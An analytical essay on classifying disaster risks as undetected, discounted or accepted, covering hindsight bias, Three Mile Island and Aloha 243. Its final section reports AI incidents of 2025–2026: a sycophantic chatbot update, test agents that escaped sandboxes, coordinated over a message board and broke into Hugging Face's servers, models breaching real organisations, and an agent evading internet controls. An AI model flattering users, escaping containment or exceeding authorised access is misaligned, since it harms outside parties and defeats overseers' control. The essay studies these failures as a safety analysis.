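If learning of a disaster doubles its apparent probability, it can change how an investigator classifies the risk. Suppose *t* is 1 percent and the evidence supported a probability of 0.6 percent. The risk was undetected, but in hindsight the probability looks like 1.2 percent, so the investigator concludes that managers discounted the risk. Doubling would not change the classification if the probability were 0.3 percent, which would stay below *t*, or 3 percent, which was already above it. The doubling may not apply to disasters this rare, however, since even the least likely outcome in the experiment seemed to have about a 6 percent chance beforehand.

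Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested a decision with an explicit threshold. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city could keep an operator on duty all winter to raise the bridge when ice or debris threatened to cause a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so he was worth hiring only if the annual chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent, which was in effect *t*.

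One group of 25 students heard the evidence at a planning meeting, before the city had decided whether to hire the operator, and 6 of them (24 percent) wanted to hire one. The other 51 students heard almost the same testimony at a trial, after the city had not hired an operator and a barge had jammed under the bridge and caused a flood. The judge told them to estimate the probability of a flood from what the city had known at the time, but 29 of them (57 percent) found the city liable. The judge also warned about half of these 51 students about hindsight and asked them to imagine other ways events could have turned out. The warning made almost no difference, as 56 percent of the students who heard it found the city liable, compared with 58 percent of those who did not.

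If investigators thought like these students and assessed a hundred disasters with evidence as finely balanced as this, they would conclude that the deciders discounted the risk in about 57 cases. Judging beforehand, they would have put *e* above *t* in only 24 of them. Without hindsight, they would therefore have classed more than half of their "discounted" cases as "undetected". The sample was small, so the true difference between the two judgments could be anywhere from about 11 to 54 cases in a hundred.

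Hindsight bias matters much less when the evidence was strong. For the Challenger launch, *e* was about 13 percent, far above any sensible *t*, so even a large bias would not change the classification. The tsunami estimate at Fukushima is more vulnerable to it, because two courts interpreted the same evidence differently.

The Duluth result does not by itself show which group was right. As Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge, people may underestimate the chance of something that has not happened yet. Here, though, the students at the planning meeting were probably closer to the truth. The river had reached dangerous levels in only 5 of the previous 60 years, or about 8 percent. If a flood required both high water and a blockage, its annual chance was below 10 percent. Some of the difference between the groups may also have come from the setting, since a trial, unlike a planning meeting, invites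 people to assign blame.

Hindsight bias is usually weaker than in the Duluth experiment, where the effect was about 0.8 standard deviations. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, found a correlation of 0.17 across 122 studies, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. In the Duluth experiment, an average-sized effect would have raised the share of students who favoured the precaution from 24 to about 39 percent, roughly doubling the odds, as in Fischhoff's experiment. About 15 cases in a hundred would then have changed class, rather than 33.

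Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online collection of replications, lists a 2021 replication with 890 participants that found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failed replications from 2024 and 2025. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of what they had expected shifted towards the outcome, as usual, but they rated the outcome as less foreseeable after learning it. A disaster might therefore seem unforeseeable to some investigators, which would make them more likely to call the risk undetected.

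People may also be able to set aside a known outcome if they are given the right instructions. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome gave it an average probability of 59 percent in hindsight, and 49 percent when the researchers then asked for a foresight judgement. Investigators could similarly ask specialists who have not heard of the disaster to estimate *e* from the original documents. This would be hard for a disaster as famous as Challenger, but it might work for an obscure chemical accident.

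Hindsight can justify changing a judgment of risk. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, treats an outcome as possible evidence of how risky a decision was. If a new kind of battery explodes in its first week, the chance of an explosion was probably higher than its makers believed. But the explosion happened after the launch, so it is not a reason to raise *e* for the launch.

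People can also think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, even when they know exactly what the risk was. This is outcome bias, which Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated in 1988 by asking 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to judge medical decisions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated one of the cases online with 692 people. In it, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that killed 8 percent of patients. Participants read that either he or his doctor had chosen the operation, and that it had either succeeded or failed.

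Participants rated the decision to operate 1.78 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed, on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Even the 44 participants who said the outcome should not count gave higher ratings after a success. Dillon and Tinsley's participants may have done something similar if they thought well of a manager because a near miss had turned out all right.

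The 8 percent risk was known and accepted whatever happened to the patient, so outcome bias doesn't have to affect how anyone classifies a case. It could when *b* is unclear. Investigators who already think badly of a decision may be quicker to believe that the managers knew of the danger, and so classify a discounted risk as accepted. The experiment did not test this, because participants did not have to guess what the man or his doctor believed.

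### Risk analyses in court

A written comparison of costs and deaths would be the best evidence that a company had accepted a risk, but lawsuits give companies a reason not to write one. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), Viscusi gave almost 500 jury-eligible people one of several scenarios about a car accident. In some, the company had rejected a safety improvement after comparing its cost with its benefits. Even a sound analysis did not make the mock jurors less likely to award punitive damages.

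The mock jurors did not treat the company's analysis as a defence, although it should have been one under the usual American test for negligence. That test, as Judge Learned Hand expressed it, compares the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of an injury, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which *B* < *PL*, so an analysis that correctly shows the opposite is a defence. The jurors also imposed larger penalties when the company had followed government practice and assigned a higher value to a human life, which places more weight on preventing deaths, apparently because they used that value as a starting point for the award.

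In the abstract of a working-paper version, Viscusi claimed that risk analyses led to punitive awards more often. In the abstract of the published article, he claimed only that sound analyses did not make such awards less likely. On either claim, a company would have little to gain in court by keeping a record of its analysis.

Viscusi thought real juries behaved similarly. In 1994 a six-year-old boy died in South Carolina when he was thrown from a Chrysler minivan whose rear door had opened in a crash. A better latch would have cost 50 cents per vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling, but Chrysler thought the old one posed no significant risk. A jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. Jurors, Viscusi suggested, compare 50 cents with the death of a particular child, rather than the cost for every vehicle with the number of deaths a company could expect to prevent.

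Later experiments gave some support to his findings. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, again found that mock jurors punished companies for weighing risk against cost, although the size of the award depended on how the company presented its analysis. In a separate experiment, model jury instructions did not produce the intended awards. Viscusi reported in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors.

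Other legal scholars objected to drawing conclusions about the courts from this kind of research. In *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, Vidmar criticized a book of related studies, to which Viscusi contributed, for "overreaching". One difference from the experiments is that a real jury has to discuss its verdict and knows that somebody will have to pay.

Even if the critics are right, companies may avoid written analyses if their lawyers believe that juries punish companies for them. In a later paper, *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, Viscusi suggests that large punitive awards may have discouraged carmakers from weighing cost against risk systematically. He gives General Motors' faulty ignition switches as an example of the result. The experiments didn't test this explanation, and a company could have poor safety practices for many other reasons.

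If he is right, some managers may discuss a danger aloud, decide to live with it and write nothing down. Investigators would later find an engineer's warning but no sign that the managers had believed it, and would probably conclude that the managers had discounted the risk. Other managers may never do the calculation and so never realise how serious the danger is. In those cases, the fear of lawsuits would make accepted risk less common, not just harder to see. That fear may help explain why the clearest forecast of deaths in the 737 MAX records came from the regulator and not from Boeing.

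Hindsight and missing records can both make discounted risk look more common than it is. Suppose 90 disasters divide equally among the three classes. If hindsight makes 10 of the 30 undetected risks look discounted, and missing records do the same to 15 of the 30 accepted ones, investigators will count 20 undetected, 55 discounted and 15 accepted. They might then recommend that companies focus on getting managers to believe warnings, even though managers in 15 of those 55 cases had believed the warning and accepted the risk without leaving a record.

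## Theories of disaster and cases the three classes cannot sort

An investigator with complete records and no hindsight bias would still find some disasters hard to classify. The test depends on identifying the deciders, the hazard, the evidence and the threshold *t*, and at least one of these is often unclear.

### Who knew

Boeing knew that the stronger version of MCAS relied on one sensor, in the sense that some people at the company knew, but Michael Teal approved it without knowing this.

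Sometimes nobody in an organisation sees a serious danger, although its members know enough between them to work it out. Suppose an engineer at a chemical plant knows that a valve sticks on 1 in 50 uses. An operator knows that the plant uses it three times a year, and a trainer knows that half of all crews would mishandle a stuck valve and cause an explosion. The annual chance of an explosion is 3 × 1/50 × 1/2, or 3 percent. If *t* is 1 percent, then under the test the plant's managers have discounted a risk they have never heard of.

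The best fix is to estimate *e* twice, once from the evidence that had reached the managers and once from all the evidence the organisation had. If only the second estimate is above *t*, the warning never reached the managers, and more open-minded managers would not have helped. If both are above *t*, the managers heard the warning and did not believe it.

### How to describe the hazard

Engineers had known for years that Challenger's booster joints could leak, but on the night before the launch Thiokol and NASA still disagreed about whether the cold would make one fail. A narrowly described hazard can never be more probable than a broader one that includes it. A company can therefore make almost any disaster look undetected by describing it in enough detail, while its critics can make it look detected by describing it broadly, for example as a rocket explosion, which everybody knows can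 happen.

One solution is to describe the hazard only as precisely as decision-makers needed to choose a precaution. Knowing that hot gas was getting past the seals was reason enough for NASA to redesign the joint, but waiting for a warmer day also required evidence about temperature. An investigator should then use the broad description to assess the decision to keep flying in 1985, and the narrower one to assess the decision to launch Challenger in January 1986.

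This works less well when the only effective precaution was to give up the technology. A ban on air travel would prevent every crash, and anyone could propose it without knowing anything about a particular aircraft. Such a drastic precaution calls for a much higher *t*, which may partly explain the conflicting verdicts on Fukushima.

### Tests that nobody ran

Grünenthal had no evidence that thalidomide could harm a fetus, but it had not tested the drug on pregnant animals. If *e* included the results of every test a company could have run, almost no risks would count as undetected, because some test would have revealed almost any hazard. If *e* includes only existing results, a company can keep *e* low by not testing.

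Organisations omit tests for various reasons. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) gives two examples from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had waived a required test of some of the plant's iodine filters, which turned out to have lost part of their capacity. The firm that designed the plant had never systematically checked how well the control room would work in a serious accident, although it had recognised during the design that operators might face too many alarms. Neither example shows that anyone feared what a test would reveal.

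Wilful ignorance is hard to classify when managers have only a weak suspicion. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a product has a defect, and that a defective product would have a 10 percent chance of killing someone. The manager's *b* is 0.5 percent, below a *t* of 1 percent. A cheap test would either clear the product or raise *b* to 10 percent. If the manager refuses the test, the risk still counts as undetected, even though the manager bears some blame for refusing.

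It seems best to limit *e* to evidence that existed, and to record separately whether a practical test was available, who decided against running it and why. The risk then counts as "undetected and untested", which is a reason to require testing rather than to excuse the company.

### Underestimated risks and unwritten thresholds

People can accept a serious risk and still be wrong about how serious it is. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after estimating that an unmodified fleet would have 15 more fatal crashes, and it may still have underestimated the risk because it trusted pilots to follow its directive. If *t* is 1 percent, *b* is 2 percent and *e* is 10 percent, the risk counts as accepted, although the decision-makers thought it was only a fifth as large as it was.

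The right remedy depends on the highest probability of disaster the decision-makers would have accepted. If it was 5 percent, accurate information would have stopped them, as it would have if they had discounted the risk. If it was 20 percent, they would have gone ahead even with accurate information, and only a penalty or somebody else's veto might have stopped them.

That figure is hard to infer from what people do after a disaster. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Charles Perrow writes that NASA had reportedly thought a fire like the one that killed three Apollo astronauts on the launch pad was possible, and had run the risk. NASA redesigned the system after the fire, but Perrow suspects it may have done so because of bad publicity rather than a new estimate of the danger.

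The threshold *t* is usually just as unclear. One NASA office called foam loss an "accepted flight risk" without saying how likely a fatal strike would have to be before NASA stopped flying. Perrow thinks companies avoid admitting they calculated a risk because the admission would make them liable. He calls accidents from calculated risks a messy category, "open to debate after the fact and hidden from view before it".

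The same organisation may also use several thresholds for acceptable risk. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission ruled that existing nuclear plants, and those it would license over the next four years, did not need a backup system for emergency shutdown, because adding one would cost too much. In effect, it tolerated a risk in those plants that it thought too high for later ones.

If *t* is unknown, an investigator can state the range of values over which the classification holds. For the Challenger launch, that range was very wide. The classification of Fukushima is much less secure, given the rough estimate of 1 in 1,000 a year. The risk was discounted if *t* was 1 in 10,000 and the managers believed the true figure was lower, but undetected if *t* was 1 in 500.

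### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

Perrow's own theory is a more basic challenge to the three classes, because he thought some disasters happen when failures everyone knew about combine in ways nobody could have foreseen. His main example was Three Mile Island.

On 28 March 1979, a leak from a water filter tripped some valves and cut off the supply of cold water to the plant's cooling system. The backup supply didn't work because workers had left two of its valves closed after a routine test. A tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have shown this. As pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. The light for this valve showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators assumed that it had closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

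Emergency pumps came on automatically, but the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure. The operators feared that the system would fill completely, which could damage it, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The reactor core was actually running out of water. More than 100 alarms had gone off, and no instrument directly measured the water level in the core. The Kemeny Commission estimated that the metal casing failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods, although almost all the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant.

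Perrow called this a "normal accident", one that is bound to happen eventually, even if rarely, in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that the system's parts affect one another in ways that people do not expect or cannot see, and tight coupling means that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so the collapse of its sociology department would not bring down physics. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple.

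Engineers cannot check every combination of faults in a plant like Three Mile Island. Operators testified that it had one or two thousand valves, and that one or two would sometimes be in the wrong position for no good reason. Even 1,000 valves form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three.

The risk of this exact sequence therefore looks undetected, but engineers had already estimated the risk of *some* damaging sequence. According to the Kemeny Commission, a 1974 government study implied that an accident like this one was to be expected by then, since American plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years in total. If that means about one accident per 400 reactor-years, a company with a single reactor faced a risk of 0.25 percent a year. The NRC, responsible for about 70 reactors, could expect an accident every six years or so. Based on the same study, *e* could be below *t*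 for the company but far above it for the regulator.

There were also warnings about this sequence. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the emergency pumps. The plant avoided serious damage, partly because the reactor was at only 9 percent power. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, wrote that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. His colleagues wanted the company to warn its customers. As Perrow tells it, their memo reached a manager in customer service, who eventually said at a water cooler something to the effect that it was okay. The engineer who had asked him was not sure what he meant, and nobody sent the warning.

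Perrow did not think this made the accident foreseeable. Nuclear operators were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and the manager had other work that seemed more urgent. Some Babcock & Wilcox experts also worried that leaving the pumps on would overfill the system. The company changed its instructions after the accident, but the new ones proved dangerous at another plant, and it moved back towards the old ones. Perrow argued that investigators who cannot imagine a disaster without warnings will dig until they find "what can pass for an unheeded warning". *On the Edge* (Marcus and Nichols, 1999) similarly says that victims' lawyers "invariably" find a smoking gun, though it cites the research as evidence that heeding warnings could have prevented many accidents.

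Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, concluded that it was not, and that management failures readily explain it. He has the stronger case about Babcock & Wilcox, because the memo described the same valve, mistake and consequence, which made it much more specific than a typical event report. Perrow is more convincing about the operators, who had never seen the memo and whose instruments contradicted one another.

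Perrow's theory would not be refuted if it lost its best example, but the loss would suggest that normal accidents are uncommon. Perrow did not count Challenger or Chernobyl as normal accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, which proposes a different approach to designing safe systems, calls the theory "unnecessarily pessimistic" about what engineers can do.

### Aloha 243 and epistemic accidents

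A disaster can also have a single, simple cause that engineers thought impossible because of a technical belief that was false, though they had sound reasons to hold it. The sociologist John Downer called such disasters "epistemic accidents" in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010).

His example is Aloha Airlines flight 243. On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot section of the roof tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane.

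Every flight stretches an airliner's skin slightly as the cabin pressure rises, and after many flights the metal can crack from fatigue. Boeing designed the 737 so that a crack would do limited damage. Metal strips called tear straps divided the skin into squares about 10 inches across. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to change direction, so that the skin would flap open and release the air without tearing further. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long.

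Boeing's engineers assumed that the worst damage would come from a broken engine blade, so they tested the straps by driving two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage. The skin flapped open safely. To test the skin's resistance to fatigue, they pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the aircraft's intended life, and found no major cracks. They later tested an old airframe, which also performed as they had predicted.

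But the fuselage in the 150,000-cycle test was new, dry and properly glued. Aloha's aircraft was 19 years old and had spent its life on short flights through warm, salty air. The glue that bonded its overlapping aluminium sheets had also been difficult to apply, because it gathered moisture if it was too cold and began to set early if it was too warm. Where the bond was poor, salt water got between the sheets and corroded them. The corrosion forced the sheets apart and strained the rivets, and tiny cracks grew from neighbouring rivet holes. Engineers knew that such cracks occurred, but believed none could grow to 40 inches between inspections. In fact, a row of them could suddenly join into one crack too long for the tear straps to stop.

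Downer argues that diligence cannot rule out such surprises. A test has to simplify the world, and engineers rely on the theories they are testing to decide what to leave out. Boeing counted pressure cycles because engineers believed that these were what mattered for fatigue. A perfectly representative test would have needed hundreds of aircraft, decades of flying and every possible manufacturing fault.

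Unlike normal accidents, epistemic accidents are likely to happen again until somebody finds the false belief behind them. Two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months in 1954 before investigators found that stress at the corners of their square windows caused cracks. Downer also expects more of these accidents in new technologies, where engineers have less experience to correct their theories.

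A reasonable belief that proves false would normally produce an undetected risk. But Downer's argument is also a problem for the discounted class, because engineers always have unresolved doubts about their work, and before an accident there may be no way to tell which ones matter. If so, experts may not agree on a value of *e* to compare with *t*. However, *e* is a probability, so it can allow for disagreement among experts, and Downer accepts that some knowledge claims are better than others. His argument is a good reason to give *e* as a range and to avoid treating every old doubt as a warning.

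### The warnings at Aloha

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, did not treat Aloha 243 as unforeseeable. Its report, *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, gave the probable cause as the airline's failure to detect serious damage to the glued joints. The board thought Aloha's eight-year interval between some inspections was too long to catch corrosion early.

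The NTSB also criticised the FAA and Boeing. Boeing had found problems with the bonding early in production, but neither organisation had ensured a complete fix. Boeing later proposed inspecting all the overlapping joints, but the FAA's 1987 directive did not require inspections of all of them. Downer acknowledges that the aviation industry had long known that flaws in some early 737 fuselages could make the skin crack.

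Downer replies that inspectors could see these cracks without understanding them, because they had been taught that cracks grew slowly and that a torn skin would flap open safely. His view that Aloha was not unusually careless has some support. Aloha's president told the Los Angeles Times, in *Aloha Maintenance Checks Inadequate, FAA Found*, that FAA inspectors had called the faults they found typical of American airlines, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Downer concedes that readers may prefer a more conventional explanation of Aloha, and says that his theory does not depend on the case. That is fair, but it leaves him with very little evidence of how common epistemic accidents are, only an argument that they exist.

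The warnings showed that the joints could crack, though not that the roof would come off. Knowing about the cracking was enough to inspect the rest of the joints. People got better at finding the hazard once they understood it. The Flight Safety Foundation reports about a dozen cases of widespread fatigue damage since the Aloha accident, including a hidden 20-inch crack that maintenance workers found in a Boeing 727 joint in 1998.

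### Which repairs work

Both disasters are much easier to sort when each decision has its own entry, with a date and a record of who knew what.

| Decision | What the deciders had | What others had | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing and the FAA certify the 737, 1960s | Successful tests | Nothing known to contradict them | Undetected |
| Babcock & Wilcox sends no warning, 1978 | Its engineers' memos | A similar analysis by an outside engineer | Discounted |
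| Three Mile Island's operator keeps the reactor running, early 1979 | An earlier failure of the relief valve; a complaint about the control room | The memos | Undetected, or discounted if the manufacturer's knowledge counts |
| The FAA requires inspections of only some joints, 1987 | Boeing's proposal to inspect them all | Perhaps nothing more | Probably discounted |

The most useful repair is to classify decisions rather than disasters. Downer's case about Aloha is strongest for the certification and the NTSB's is strongest for the inspections, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Recording who knew about a risk helps almost as much, because it shows whether decision-makers never received a warning or received it and were not convinced. Recording when evidence became available prevents an investigator from using the torn fuselage as proof that Boeing should have distrusted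 its tests twenty years earlier.

These repairs need documents with names and dates. Investigators had such documents for the shuttles, but they were probably unavailable for most of the cases in a survey of 800 structural failures. The repairs therefore make individual classifications more reliable but do not improve the accident counts.

Some cases will inevitably mix the classes, but investigators can too easily call any difficult case "mixed". The label is informative only if they specify the mixture, such as two decision-makers with different beliefs, or one person who accepted a risk but underestimated it. The remedy for an underestimated risk also depends on whether knowing the truth would have changed the decision, which is hard to determine because few managers write down in advance what would make them stop.

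## AI deployment decisions of 2025 and 2026

AI developers have begun to publish dated accounts of their own failures, sometimes within days. None of the failures described here was a catastrophe, but the accounts allow a rough estimate of *e* and *b* for each decision. The companies wrote most of these accounts, which usually identify the people involved only as a team, responders or leaders. Court cases or investigations may reveal more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI about the most serious of these incidents.

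### The chatbot that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before it launched an update to GPT-4o. Automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, yet the launch process did not include a test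 for it. OpenAI launched the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later described this as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

The good result in the trial with users did little to show whether OpenAI had built a helpful model or a flattering one, because either could have done well. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were at least sensitive to the difference between the two.

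OpenAI had good reason to suspect a problem with the model's personality, and discounted it. Whether it discounted a serious harm is less clear, because discomfort with a chatbot's tone is weak evidence that the chatbot will push someone in a crisis towards a dangerous decision. But *t* has to be very low for a product with so many users, because an update that harms one user in a million harms 500 people. Discounted risk is therefore a slightly better description, though hindsight may be part of the reason it seems so, because OpenAI wrote its account a week after the launch, when it already knew which of the testers' remarks had mattered.

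The company promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block future launches, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the numbers looked good.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

That promise covered launches, but the next incident happened during an internal test. Running a model in a laboratory still counts as a release decision here, because it means operating the system, and these models caused harm outside the company before anyone had decided to sell them.

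In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet, and turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents escaped the sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

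METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test would be scored.

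OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives a timeline of what its staff knew.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team had seen an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | Responders to a security alert had traced it to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
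| 5–6 July | Responders had found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server | Staff rebuilt the server and blocked the known routes |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 19–20 July | A new alert had led investigators to the Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI stopped the test and informed Hugging Face |

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

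The advice of 27 June is the clearest case of discounted risk in the timeline. The on-call staff knew that agents were communicating without authorisation and using an internal server to reach other parts of the network. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the staff expected a serious break-in and let the test run anyway. But the timeline doesn't include the reason for their advice, and it would help to know how many other alerts they were handling that week.

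The restart on 7 July needs two estimates of *e*, one based on what the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents knew, and one based on what the whole organisation knew. The leaders knew that agents had taken over a server and that staff had closed the routes the agents had used, but they did not understand that agents were cooperating through a message board. They were a little like the Maastricht builders who trusted their steel support. On the leaders' evidence alone, it is arguable whether *e* was above *t*. Other people at OpenAI also knew that agents had been sharing what they learned and had reached the internet before. When their knowledge is included, *e* was high, and the organisation as a whole discounted the risk. More cautious leaders might have waited longer, but the leaders would have decided better if they had heard from the team that saw the message board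 in May.

OpenAI has given two slightly different answers on whether the earlier incidents were warnings. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have" led to one.

The evidence supports the stronger wording because the June alert involved the same test and server as the July intrusion, and agents using the same kind of message board. The alert did not identify Hugging Face as a target, but nobody needed to know the target to stop the test. There is less reason to call the May observations a warning about Hugging Face in particular. OpenAI's investigators later found that agents in unrelated work had used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face that month, but it is unclear whether anyone noticed at the time.

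OpenAI also already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It used them on many of its training runs but not on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the hack until a week after it happened.

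METR's investigation is good independent evidence of what the agents did, but not of what OpenAI's staff knew. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training and the company's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version, although METR said this version omitted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

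### Transcripts nobody had read

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest intrusion was in April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The test environments were misconfigured and connected to the internet, and the models mistakenly treated the systems they attacked as simulated.

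Anthropic found all three intrusions by 24 July, a day after it started looking, but the evidence of the first had been in its files for about three months. It is better to call this risk "undetected and unread" than discounted, because a transcript that nobody has read is like a test that nobody has run. Under a literal reading of the test, *e* includes everything in those files, so the risk would count as discounted. That seems wrong, because nobody at Anthropic had noticed it.

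AI developers record so much of what their models do that incidents will often go unnoticed in the records. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, or about 47,000 for each intrusion. If each intrusion took place in a single run, an employee who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 2 percent chance of finding one. Searching all the records for signs of internet access was much more effective, but apparently nobody at Anthropic thought of doing it on this scale until another company had an accident.

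Anthropic acted within two days on a warning from a competitor, although its own models had already done the damage by then. It suspended all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found signs that models might have reached the internet. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions a temporary halt in training. Before the Macondo blowout, by contrast, Transocean had failed to pass a warning from one of its own rigs to another.

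### Releasing a model rated Critical

In all these cases, the people in charge seem not to have known about the danger or to have thought it was small. By contrast, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was dangerous and then released it.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This level comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for models that could cause severe harm. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

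By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received this rating. The company released Astra two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026) and restricted access to the most powerful cyber tools.

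A Critical rating describes what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause serious harm. Suppose *t* is 1 percent and OpenAI's leaders thought an unprotected Astra had a 20 percent chance of causing a serious attack within a year. If they believed their safeguards would prevent 99 percent of such attacks, *b* was about 0.2 percent at release, and Astra was a heeded hazard. If they believed the safeguards would prevent only 90 percent, *b* was about 2 percent, and they accepted the risk. The classification depends almost entirely on how much they trusted the safeguards, which can't be inferred from the rating.

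There is some evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned customers that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A company would not want to annoy its customers for no reason, but an organization can accept the drawbacks of a precaution and still expect too much of it, as the FAA may have done after the Lion Air crash. The July incident was also a reason to doubt safeguards in general. Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but Axios reports that another model from the same family had given itself administrator access during a test on 19 July.

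Whatever OpenAI's leaders believed about the hazard, they put it in writing before the release, despite the legal danger that Viscusi attributed to such records. OpenAI's lawyers may have worried less about this record because the company published a capability rating rather than an estimate of deaths or damage.

### Pauses and a withdrawn pledge

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The company moved staff to security and safety work, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the incident and the early evidence about Astra.

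According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run again got past OpenAI's internet controls on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training and tool use by its most capable models. A few days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

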